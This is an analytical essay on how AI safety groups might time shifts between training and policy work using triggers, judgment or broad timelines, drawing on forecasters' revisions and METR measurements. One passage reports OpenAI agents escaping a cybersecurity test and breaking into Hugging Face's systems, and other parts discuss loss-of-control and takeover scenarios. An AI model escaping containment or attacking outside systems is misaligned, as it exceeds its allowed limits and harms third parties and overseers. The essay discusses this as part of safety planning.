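Defence planners also have a method for threats they cannot predict. They list what the government must be able to do and test the list against many possible threats. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* applies this method to AI. It describes government capabilities, not those of AI models, and each pairs a function with a target, such as "contain" with "computing infrastructure".

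Britain's experience with pandemics shows why one likely scenario is a poor basis for planning. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government's preparations didn't account for spread by people without symptoms, the defining feature of COVID-19. Planning for several scenarios can also mislead if the list is lopsided. US homeland security officials once used 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, and this skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

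To avoid this, *Capability-Based Planning* builds its scenarios systematically. It covers loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks. For each of these four classes of threat, three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations of answers, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each. For loss of control, the questions are whether access to the AI is concentrated in a few hands, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has begun to improve itself. The team chose scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, and where several fitted one combination, it took the more severe.

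Raters then put each pairing of a capability and a scenario through three gates, asking whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales. A government picks a decision rule and counts the scenarios in which a capability satisfies it, rather than adding up the scores. Under the "no-regret" rule, for example, a capability counts wherever it is needed, at least partly effective and free of severe side effects. Other rules count only capabilities that change the outcome of a crisis, or only those that nothing else can replace in the worst scenarios.

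The team rated 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule, so a government could start on both before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive capabilities, which mobilizing institutions satisfied in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed AI system satisfied in 32%, the highest share of any capability. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government missing any of those 12 would fail. Loss-of-control scenarios also most often required a capability that governments could not improvise, in 62% of cases compared with 36% of cyber cases.

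These figures are the research team's own guesses about powers that governments have mostly never used, and the team treats its rankings as tentative. The choice of scenarios also implicitly weights the results, because a library with more cyberattacks would favour different capabilities. The team concedes that it specifies which capabilities a government should hold but not when to start building them, which is the most important gap for anyone choosing triggers.

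The Thames method could fill part of that gap. Suppose a legal power to make cloud companies shut down a runaway model takes two years to pass and put into practice, and a trained response team takes six months to set up. Both fail the improvisation gate, but they need different triggers, and work on the legal power may need to start now. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, does propose triggers for public bodies that would automatically tighten controls when certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appear, with a review every three or six months. But Xavier draws the proposal from earlier reports and scholarship and has not tested it.

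### From sea level to time horizons

The sea rises by about two centimetres between the Thames plan's five-year checks. At the current pace, the time horizon of AI models grows by nearly 80% between quarterly checks, which makes an AI trend easier to see. METR's estimates have error bars of about one doubling either way, or 3.6 months of progress, whereas almost four decades of counting Thames Barrier closures had not revealed a trend.

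The relevance of the signal is a much bigger problem for AI. Engineers can say at what water level a wall overtops, but nobody can say at what time horizon junior researchers stop being useful or lawmakers stop having a choice. The 33-fold gap that Naam found between benchmarks and real work inside OpenAI is five doublings. If horizons at work grow as fast as horizons on benchmarks, that is a year and a half of progress, five times the measurement error. The ten trainers' limit of 160 hours is therefore the weakest number in their plan, and they would do better to use a range.

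AI companies can also hide or distort evidence of progress, by keeping their best model private or tuning a model to a well-known test, whereas nobody can do this with sea level. In this respect AI is closer to defence, where Dewar and colleagues warned that a signpost must not be the product of a deliberate attempt to mislead. A safety group that wins a slowdown also changes the quantity it is watching, while the Environment Agency can't change the level of the North Sea.

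Working back from the lead time does carry over to AI strategy, and so does the Thames planners' experience of getting lead times wrong. The 74-hour trigger the ten should use at the current pace is based on a useful briefing taking three months. If briefings take six months, the trigger falls to about 42 hours. If they take nine, a threefold error like the largest in the Thames plan, it falls to 23 hours, which public models have already passed.

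## The case for judging as the evidence comes in

Nobody knows whether junior researchers stop being useful at an AI time horizon of 30 hours, 160 hours or never. People who prefer discretion see this as a reason not to commit to a number. They think a group that reads widely and meets often can change course when the evidence as a whole persuades it, whatever form that evidence takes.

Samuel Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, took this approach in 2024 when he listed what a company like his would have to achieve for the arrival of broadly superhuman AI to go well. He divided the list into three chapters according to how capable the strongest models were, and set no dates or test scores for moving from one chapter to the next. He wrote that nothing in it was a firm commitment by Anthropic and that most of his colleagues would disagree with some of it. In the middle chapter,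 AI can replace people in any job done remotely, including AI research. It is hard to write a trigger for this stage because Bowman expected it to begin gradually and ambiguously, though perhaps to end abruptly. He wanted Anthropic to have a formal safety policy, but warned that too much detail too early could commit staff to expensive work on the wrong things.

### Evidence that no plan listed

In 2026 the AI Futures Project changed which evidence it relied on most to forecast when AI will automate programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) called METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) preferred estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, on the grounds that nobody knew which time horizon, if any, would amount to full automation.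 In November, METR's assessment of the pace of work inside Anthropic influenced the project most.

If the ten trainers had adopted their 80-hour trigger in April, they would still have been months from reaching it in November. By then the forecasters who had recommended the time horizon expected AI to replace human researchers in 2027. A group using discretion could have moved its five people to policy work that month, about half a year before the rule would have required it.

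This evidence was less surprising than it looks, because the AI Futures Project's model already tracked how much AI speeds up AI progress. The size of the speed-up was surprising, since even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of the 1.7-fold figure that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment. In August, a group could have written a trigger for an outside estimate of a 1.5-fold speed-up, though it couldn't have known whether a company would let anyone in to make one. The trainers can also keep their rule and still get much of the benefit of discretion, as long as the board is free to lower the trigger at once.

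### Arguing about whether it happened

*AI 2027* made many dated predictions, so grading it is much like deciding whether a trigger has fired. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the forecast pace. That figure averaged over categories; across individual predictions, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. Progress on the 80% time horizon was slightly ahead of a typical run of their 2025 model, but a third slower than their published curve, which contained an error. The speed-up of AI research was behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August.

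Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work in public, and nobody's job depended on the answer. The trainers would have more reason to argue. Using someone else's measure reduces this problem but does not remove it. For example, METR revised its time-horizon measure in January, and the new version showed faster growth, but the trainers' plan does not specify which version counts.

Judgment has the opposite weakness, because it is only as good as the person judging. Bowman proposed testing Anthropic's safety policy by asking whether another company could copy it, put someone who thinks the dangers are nonsense in charge, and still either behave safely or visibly fail to. A policy that relies on discretion would fail that test. Ten colleagues who trust one another have less need for a policy that works whoever is in charge than a funder whose officers may leave before the decision comes.

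### Two years of revised forecasts

The AI Futures Project is a good test of judgment because it publishes its forecasts with reasons and records how they change. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An "automated coder" arrives when a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The figures for 2025 and January 2026 come from its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

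| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2031 | Their first forecasting models |
| January 2026 | AGI in December 2030 | AGI in January 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario; a new model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028, previously late 2029 | Automated coder in mid-2030, previously early 2032 | Faster growth of time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
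| August 2026 | Automated coder in November 2027 | Automated coder in January 2030 | Speed-up of programmers; company revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher during 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher during 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The milestone changes partway down, so the dates are only roughly comparable. Several newspapers made a worse mistake in January 2026, when they reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. They compared the scenario's most likely year with new medians, and some mistook Lifland's settings in the new model for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved by about two and a half years since April 2025. In November the press reported the opposite, and Croxton (2026) wrote in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts expected superintelligent AI as early as 2027.

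The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of programming about three to five years later than the earlier models had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In the autumn of 2026, METR assessed this speed-up and found that it was much bigger. The longer timelines had rested on an assumption that nobody had yet been able to check from inside a leading company.

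February's grade, which put progress at 65% of the predicted pace, is less reassuring than it sounds. At that rate, the scenario's rapid climb from automated programming to superintelligence would still begin in late 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the start in mid-2028, which was earlier than Kokotajlo's own median at the time.

In April, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the automated coder about eighteen months earlier. He shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new pace, so about a third of the change in his forecast came from his impression of one model.

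The method introduced in August uses the factor U by which AI speeds up programmers. If U − 1 doubles every d months and an automated coder corresponds to a factor of U*, the wait is

d · log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's medians were U = 2, U* = 20 and d = 5, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The full model, which lets growth accelerate, gave an earlier date. His estimate of U lay between two results. An experiment by METR found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave 4, which is probably too high. The wait would be 33 months with a factor of 1.2 and 13 months with a factor of 4. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the time horizon is easier to measure than U, so U, the forecasters' favourite indicator, would make the more contentious trigger.

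Lifland had long used his judgment to adjust his models' output. The 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he set his own median at 2030, and in August he was glad he had. Less than three months later, he expected AI that could replace researchers, which is presumably harder to build, in 2027. If this newer forecast is right, his 2025 adjustment made the earlier one worse.

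### Three more forecasters

Nikola Jurkovic, who worked with Lifland on the 2025 forecasting models, defines AGI as AI able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. His median forecast was about 2027 in December 2024, the end of 2029 in February 2026 and the end of 2027 in November 2026. He named METR's assessment of Anthropic as the main reason for the last change. The first and last dates are almost the same, but the forecast date was three years away in 2024 and is now thirteen months away. He originally advised giving less weight to projects that would be useful only after AGI and starting on later steps at once. Someone who followed that advice in 2024 and relaxed in February 2026 would now have to hurry again, with much less time.

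Jurkovic's 2024 scenario held up better than his February revision suggests. He had expected AI to do most two-hour programming tasks by the end of 2025 and to manage tasks of several days by the end of 2026. The best model measured by the end of 2025 had a time horizon of about five hours, and public models now reach 27 hours.

Ryan Greenblatt lengthened his forecast after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. But he had thought they might grow much faster, reaching eight hours by that August, and very large training runs had not produced a sudden jump. A reader asked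 whether he was reading too much into one release, since OpenAI might have been aiming for a cheap model rather than the most capable one. In 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability for the start of 2029 from 15% to a little under 30%, and called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, revised a forecast even sooner. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In February METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

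Cotra's January forecast may have been the better one. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is within her original range and far below 100 hours. The comparison is loose because METR now uses new, harder tasks, and Cotra doubted in March that anyone could build tasks long enough to test her guess. The February estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a group that changed its plans because of her March post would have acted on a measurement too imprecise to distinguish a short working day from a week and a half of work.

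### What a group following each revision would have done

If a year of training is worth twice a year of policy work, training is the better choice only while the forecaster's median is further away than the lead time. Kokotajlo's median was about 2.5 years away in January 2025, 3.2 in April, 4.4 in August and 4.9 in January 2026. It was 3.2 years away in April 2026 and 2.4 in August, and by November it was at most 14 months away. (A forecast for a whole year counts as the middle of that year. The last two figures are for the superhuman AI researcher, which should arrive somewhat before AGI.)

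The trainers, who have a lead time of eighteen months, would have tracked all these revisions without changing course until November 2026. They would then have switched once, six months before their own trigger.

A group with a longer lead time would have done worse. Suppose some founders expect to need three and a half years from first asking for money to having any influence on officials. If they had followed Kokotajlo's forecasts, they would have waited through the first half of 2025, started in August, and given up in April 2026, wasting eight months' work. If they had followed Lifland, whose median was 2032 at the end of 2024, they could have started in January 2025 and continued until November 2026. Lifland's forecast would have been a steadier guide, but the founders would have lost nearly two years.

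The choice of forecaster mattered as much as the date of the forecast. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's three forecasters gave median arrival dates for the automated coder of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, a spread of 26 months. Kokotajlo's median had moved by only about seven months since April. The founders could have averaged several forecasts, and they could have learned more by asking each forecaster for the probability of arrival within three and a half years instead of a median. Lifland's median was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070. When a forecast has such a long tail, a small change in probability can move the median by years.

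### Who was too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a regular forecaster, compared predictions about AI with eighteen months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd thinks that anyone who read the leaders' "in six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well.

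Todd's forecasts were also too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In December 2024 the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

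Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. That matters to the trainers, because demand for their graduates depends on employers as well as on benchmarks. Todd's ranking also covers eighteen months of fast progress, which favors anyone who tends to predict fast progress, and it might look different after a slow year.

Todd gives two reasons for his early mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Predicting the midpoint was reasonable at the time, but the benchmark error was avoidable. He says he had corrected both by the end of 2025.

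### Fault or honest updating

A forecaster can change a forecast often without making a mistake. If they give an event a probability p today, the probability they expect to hold tomorrow should also average p, or they should change their forecast now. The squared changes in the probability should therefore add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p) over time. Greenblatt began at 25%, which gives a limit of about 0.19. His moves down to 15% and then up to almost 30% add up to about 0.03, so he could make roughly six such pairs of moves before the total looked suspicious.

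The direction of the changes is more worrying. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecasts will move next. It reports that every forecaster in its sample who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date, and it admits to a feeling about the direction of the next move. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, then earlier three times. If the direction of each move were a coin toss, seven moves would include at most one reversal about 11% of the time. This is weak evidence of slow updating, partly because honest moves needn't be equally likely in both directions.

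Forecasts also shifted more than the underlying trend did. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes publishing an explanation of why timelines had lengthened just as they were shortening again. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, with no slowdown in late 2025. GPT-5 was on trend but widely seen as a flop. Yet between February 2025 and February 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their predicted date for AGI two years later, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

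Greenblatt's change in August 2025 was honest, since he had thought a jump plausible and it hadn't come. The November changes are harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks many people were making up for earlier failures to update, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. Todd's scoring partly supports that complaint, since the companies' leaders had exaggerated only a little. But others had reason to wait for an outside evaluator, because the companies stand to gain from such claims.

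Groups can also ignore many revisions, even honest ones. Greenblatt's probability for the start of 2029 went from 25% to 15% to nearly 30%. Under the trainers' rule, a project due to produce results at that date should stop only if the probability is above 50%, so it should have continued under all three of his forecasts.

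## The case for acting now without waiting for a signal

Groups with written triggers and groups that rely on judgment both expect to recognise the moment to change course. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that nobody should count on such a moment. Others have since argued that the signal has already come, or that the stakes are too high to wait for one.

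### Smoke and fire alarms

Yudkowsky's essay starts from a psychology experiment in which Latané and Darley (1968, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*) let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When the other two people in the room were actors pretending not to care, 10% did. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported anything, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. If all three had behaved as they would have alone, somebody would have reported the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), instead of 38%.

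Yudkowsky thinks the students stayed in the smoky room because none of them wanted to look panicky. Each tried to seem calm while checking the others, who were doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and Yudkowsky couldn't remember one that had meant a real fire. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so people can leave without embarrassment. On this view, people who put off work on AI safety think they are waiting for evidence, but they are actually waiting for something that makes it socially acceptable to act, and no AI result will do that. The experiment is only suggestive here, because the students had no plan and a few minutes to react, while safety groups have years to think.

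In 2017 Yudkowsky used a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell to answer people who said AGI was too far off for useful safety work and proposed starting later. If astronomers saw aliens on their way to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day, and anyone who proposed doing nothing yet should be able to show a schedule of what to start and when. The ten trainers have such a schedule, so this argument counts against waiting without one, not against triggers. Their written rule also works a little like an alarm, because nobody looks foolish for doing what all ten agreed to do, though a legislator who never saw the rule could still find them alarmist.

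Besides embarrassment, FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, an open textbook chapter, gives Latané and Darley's second explanation for why people do less in groups, which is that each assumes somebody else will act. Naming the person who decides might fix that, but an alarm doesn't. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay added that people obey alarms because schools drill them from childhood, which suggests that a group should rehearse its rule before it needs it.

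Another reader questioned whether any warning is possible. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the last one. That expectation is correct, but it gives no warning. If AI advanced only through breakthroughs of this kind, every signpost would be useless. Time horizons have grown far more steadily, so a group can see some progress coming, though perhaps not the step that matters most.

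METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic came close to being a fire alarm. Several forecasters publicly changed their dates within days. If most of the information was already out, as Mowshowitz argued, then the assessment worked partly by giving them permission to do so. Yudkowsky's theory would predict this, though he expected no such alarm. If the forecasters are right about 2027, the assessment also came late, leaving groups about a year when the trainers need eighteen months for a cohort.

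### Promises nobody made in 2020

Michael Dickens's *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that groups respond to warnings they missed by imagining the if-then commitments people would have written a few years ago, and then keeping them. A commitment from 2020 might have called for a pause in AI development if AI behaved in ways that looked deceptive, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. Dickens says that models have now done or nearly done all of these, and that companies should therefore pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies have put them in place. He thinks borderline cases are enough, because companies should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, before anyone can be sure.

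Events have exceeded one of his conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

The exercise is useful when change is gradual, with each new ability seeming only slightly more worrying than the last and nobody ever deciding that it is acceptable. Its weakness is that anyone writing a retroactive promise already knows which milestones have passed. "Some degree" of agency is also far vaguer than the tripwires Karnofsky wanted, which had to be precise enough to guide a test.

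Old lists of warning signs would be better evidence, and one such sign appears in the replies to Yudkowsky's essay. One reader recalled that people used to name a computer winning at the board game Go as something they would see shortly before the end, and another said it had been on their own list. A program beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Anyone who had promised to drop long projects at that point would have done so a decade ago, which was very early, because AI still cannot replace human researchers.

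### The 10% date as the deadline

Colbourn (2026) argues in *AI Risk timelines* that when the whole world is at stake, the deadline for preventing catastrophe should be the date by which the chance of AGI reaches 10%, not the median date most forecast-based plans use. Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause, wants a global treaty banning superintelligence by that 10% date. In January 2026 he read an aggregate of forecasts as giving a 10% chance of AGI before 2027, which put the deadline in 2026. He conceded that other forecasts put the 10% date in 2027, but thought this made little difference.

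The two dates can be years apart. If the chance is 20% by the end of 2027 and reaches 50% only in 2031, the 10% date comes at least three years before the median. A precaution that costs C and prevents a loss L is worth taking once the probability q satisfies

q > C / L,

so acting at 10% is right if the loss is ten times the cost. If the loss is human extinction and the cost is a few years of slower progress, the ratio is far more than ten, and even 10% is too long to wait. Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the future of AI, takes the same view of the stakes. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the costs of regulating AI too much minuscule beside those of regulating it too little, and thinks there is little risk that people would never restart AI development after stopping it.

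The argument works for a government deciding whether to allow a dangerous technology, but not for the ten trainers, who are choosing between two ways of preventing the same catastrophe. Higher stakes raise the value V of a year's training and the value W of a year's policy work in the same proportion, so the probability at which the trainers should switch, 1 − W/V, stays the same. That threshold is 10% only if training is worth about 11% more than policy work.

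Colbourn's readers also criticized the forecasts. One pointed out that a question about "weak AGI" on the forecasting site Metaculus asks for a Turing test, a language puzzle, school mathematics and an old video game, none of which makes a system dangerous. Colbourn replied that a single system able to do all four would be general enough to do much else, including AI research. The reader answered that a company could train one model on exactly those four tasks, and Colbourn agreed but noted that nobody had done so. He thought the best milestone would be a system that does AI research as well as top company staff, but the point of no return might have passed before anyone could confirm it. A trigger has the same problem, since the most relevant sign may come too late to use.

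The 10% date also depends on whose forecast a group trusts. A commenter on *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. But the forecasts in the November update by Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. By those forecasts, the 10% date is at most a few months away.

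### Work that pays off within a year

Jurkovic (2026) reasoned backwards from a date, as the Thames planners did. His *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, published on 13 November, eight days after METR's assessment, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He expects AI to accelerate AI research dramatically in 2027, and the leading company may not work out how to make its models trustworthy during that acceleration. In a substantial share of those cases, he thinks, only a pause or "aggressive pacing", a sharp limit on how fast companies advance, could prevent catastrophe. The pause or limit would have to come within 6 to 12 months, between May and November 2027, and a law or research result that arrives later can't contribute.

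He relied on a comparison by Greenblatt, who noted that the speed-up METR found appears in *AI 2027* only around March 2027. Actual progress was therefore about five months ahead of a scenario that many people had thought too fast. METR's estimate is imprecise, however, because its staff would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times Anthropic's historical rate. Assuming that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale reproduces the 1.7-fold figure that Lifland and colleagues used. Under that assumption, AI's contribution could be anywhere from 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold.

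Jurkovic thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety are doing work that is unlikely to help in time. He wants them to choose among three kinds of advocacy. They could press the AI companies to slow down or pause without waiting for governments, or lobby California for a law or executive order requiring the same. If a major incident occurs within six months, they could instead lobby Congress or the Trump administration to respond with a pause or strict pacing.

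California could act within a short deadline, but only by unusual routes. Jurkovic estimates that only 15 full-time staff work on AI safety legislation there. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a bill usually takes effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 would start in January 2028, after Jurkovic's window had closed. Acting faster would require an urgency clause (which needs a two-thirds vote), a place in the budget, emergency powers or an executive order. The US Justice Department also has a task force that challenges state AI laws.

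On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, policies on independent verification, auditors inside AI companies and kill switches. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 20 November that California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI companies, and called it premature to give up on policy. A group that waited for METR's assessment had eleven days to influence the recommendations. The ten trainers, with their three-month lead time, would have been too late even if they had switched on the day of the order. Only people already working in Sacramento could help, which supports acting before the signal.

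Jurkovic's federal option is itself an if-then plan, to lobby for a pause after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. The plan lapses in May 2027. It doesn't specify who decides whether an incident qualifies or how to measure severity, and ten times as many agents, ten times as many victims and ten times the financial damage would be very different events. The plan also requires preparation, because nobody can draft a good bill in the week after a disaster. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, the LessWrong user ethanelasky (2026) wants an ambitious text ready for that week, on the scale of the Patriot Act, but notes that advocates still disagree about whether it should require a pause or only pacing.

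Much of the technical work Jurkovic recommends would produce better signals. Outside researchers would measure AI progress, how far AI has automated research, and how companies divide their computing power. They would also work inside companies to investigate incidents and look for hidden capabilities. Company staff would help most by giving these researchers access and time. Jurkovic also wants some people to keep working on alignment and on controlling early AI systems that do research, in case superintelligence does come soon.

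### If AI takes longer

For the trainers, the difference between acting now and waiting for the 80-hour signal is smaller than this debate suggests. Under their rule, the first briefing would appear in September 2027, two months before Jurkovic's window closes. If five people moved in December 2026, it would appear in March 2027, before the window opens. Either choice leaves the field with ten fewer researchers. Moving early wastes those ten only if progress slows so much that the signal would never have come.

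A group that never goes back loses much more. Suppose the chance of AGI is 10% each year, and the trainers cut a cohort every year because that year might be the last. After five years there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that AGI had still not arrived, and the field would have fifty fewer researchers. Legislators might also have stopped listening to the trainers, who had told them every year that the next twelve months would be decisive.

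Some people think the field has already suffered part of this harm. Tsvi, who also wants to reduce existential risk, argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that people working on it put too much effort into plans that help if AGI comes within ten years, at the expense of plans that help if it takes longer. Mowshowitz, who takes 2027 seriously, worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. But he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, so he agrees with Jurkovic that the world needs more time.

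### A signal or a standing belief

People who say the trigger point has already been reached may be reporting what they always believed. Yudkowsky wanted work to begin in 2017, before any of the evidence of 2026 existed, so that evidence can't be the reason for his advice. He may still have been right, but a sceptic learns nothing new about timelines from someone who would have given the same advice in any year.

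Jurkovic does better on this test. In February 2026 he moved his median later, in November he moved it earlier again, and his advice has changed too. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), he told people to try to join the few places with real influence, mainly the companies and the government. He left the AI safety community off his list of important players because outsiders without money or connections would have little leverage. Two years later he was asking outsiders to lobby. This suggests that he responds to events, though politics may have influenced him as much as timelines.

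Yudkowsky's essay mentions betting as another test of belief, since fans who loudly predict victory back down when asked to bet. A reader of Jurkovic's 2024 post offered him a bet on whether superintelligence would arrive by mid-2029. Jurkovic declined for the time being, partly because he wasn't sure people would still be alive to collect or that money would still matter. Bets are therefore a poor test of what the most fearful people believe.

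It is better to set a condition for going back. If the trainers move five people in December 2026, they could write down beforehand what would return those five to teaching in the summer. The condition could be, for example, that METR's next assessment puts AI's contribution at Anthropic below 1.2-fold, or that the longest public time horizon is still under 40 hours in June, more than four months after it would have passed that mark at the current pace.

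## The case for spreading effort over all timelines

If the trainers wrote down what would send five people back to teaching, they would be admitting that their date may be wrong. A field that spreads its effort over many possible dates has less to undo when one turns out to be wrong. Some of its people train researchers whose work will matter in 2035, others work on laws that could pass next year, and the field adjusts the proportions as new evidence arrives.

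### A distribution too wide for one plan

In 2026, Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, argued for spreading effort over all timelines. He thinks people should hold what he calls broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His own forecast is for transformative AI, by which he roughly means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

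Ord argues that informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must assume most of the others see less clearly. Individual forecasters' ranges are also wide. Kokotajlo thought at the time that 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. He put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. On that forecast, a plan made only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being made for the wrong period.

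Ord warns officials not to use this uncertainty as an excuse to pick the date they like. He compares those who do to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. But a wide range of possible dates also keeps slow work worthwhile. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book needs about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book would keep about 80% of its value. Since a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, a 20% loss rarely changes the choice.

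The November evidence weakens this argument. If the chance that AI beats top experts before 2028 is 35% to 65%, as Lifland and colleagues now think, a five-year project that starts today keeps at most 65% of its value. An option three times as good as the runner-up would still be slightly better if it had a 65% chance of coming too late. Averaging expert forecasts is also riskier than it sounds, because most of the forecasters Todd scored expected slower progress than occurred. Their average could have covered a wide range of dates and still been centred on too late a date.

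### Thresholds nobody can check

Ord gave three examples of his threshold: AI could take over if it had the wrong goals, half of all people are permanently unemployable, or technological progress has doubled in speed. A reader objected that these are quite different events, and that people could argue for years about whether any of them had happened, as they already do about AGI. Ord agreed that they were vague but knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. He wants to forecast the deadline by which safety work must have had its effect. If he forecast something easier to check, such as AI able to replace people in 99% of today's fully remote jobs, he would still have to forecast how that date relates to the deadline. The answer would also depend on the last 1% of jobs, some of which people may keep for legal or personal reasons unrelated to danger.

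Other readers found the examples hard to define precisely. One asked which half of all people would be unemployable, since about a quarter of the world's workers were farming in 2019. Another expected AI to become able to take over only years after it met the other two conditions. A third replied that AI able to replace half of all workers would also be speeding up the thinking behind AI research at least a hundredfold, so a takeover would be possible soon afterwards. The second reader then softened "expect" to "find it plausible".

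This vagueness would make a trigger unusable, because somebody has to act on the day it fires. It matters less for spreading effort, which needs only rough probabilities. But nobody will be able to say later whether Ord's forecast was right, so a funder who relied on it would learn little from its mistakes.

### Probability and leverage

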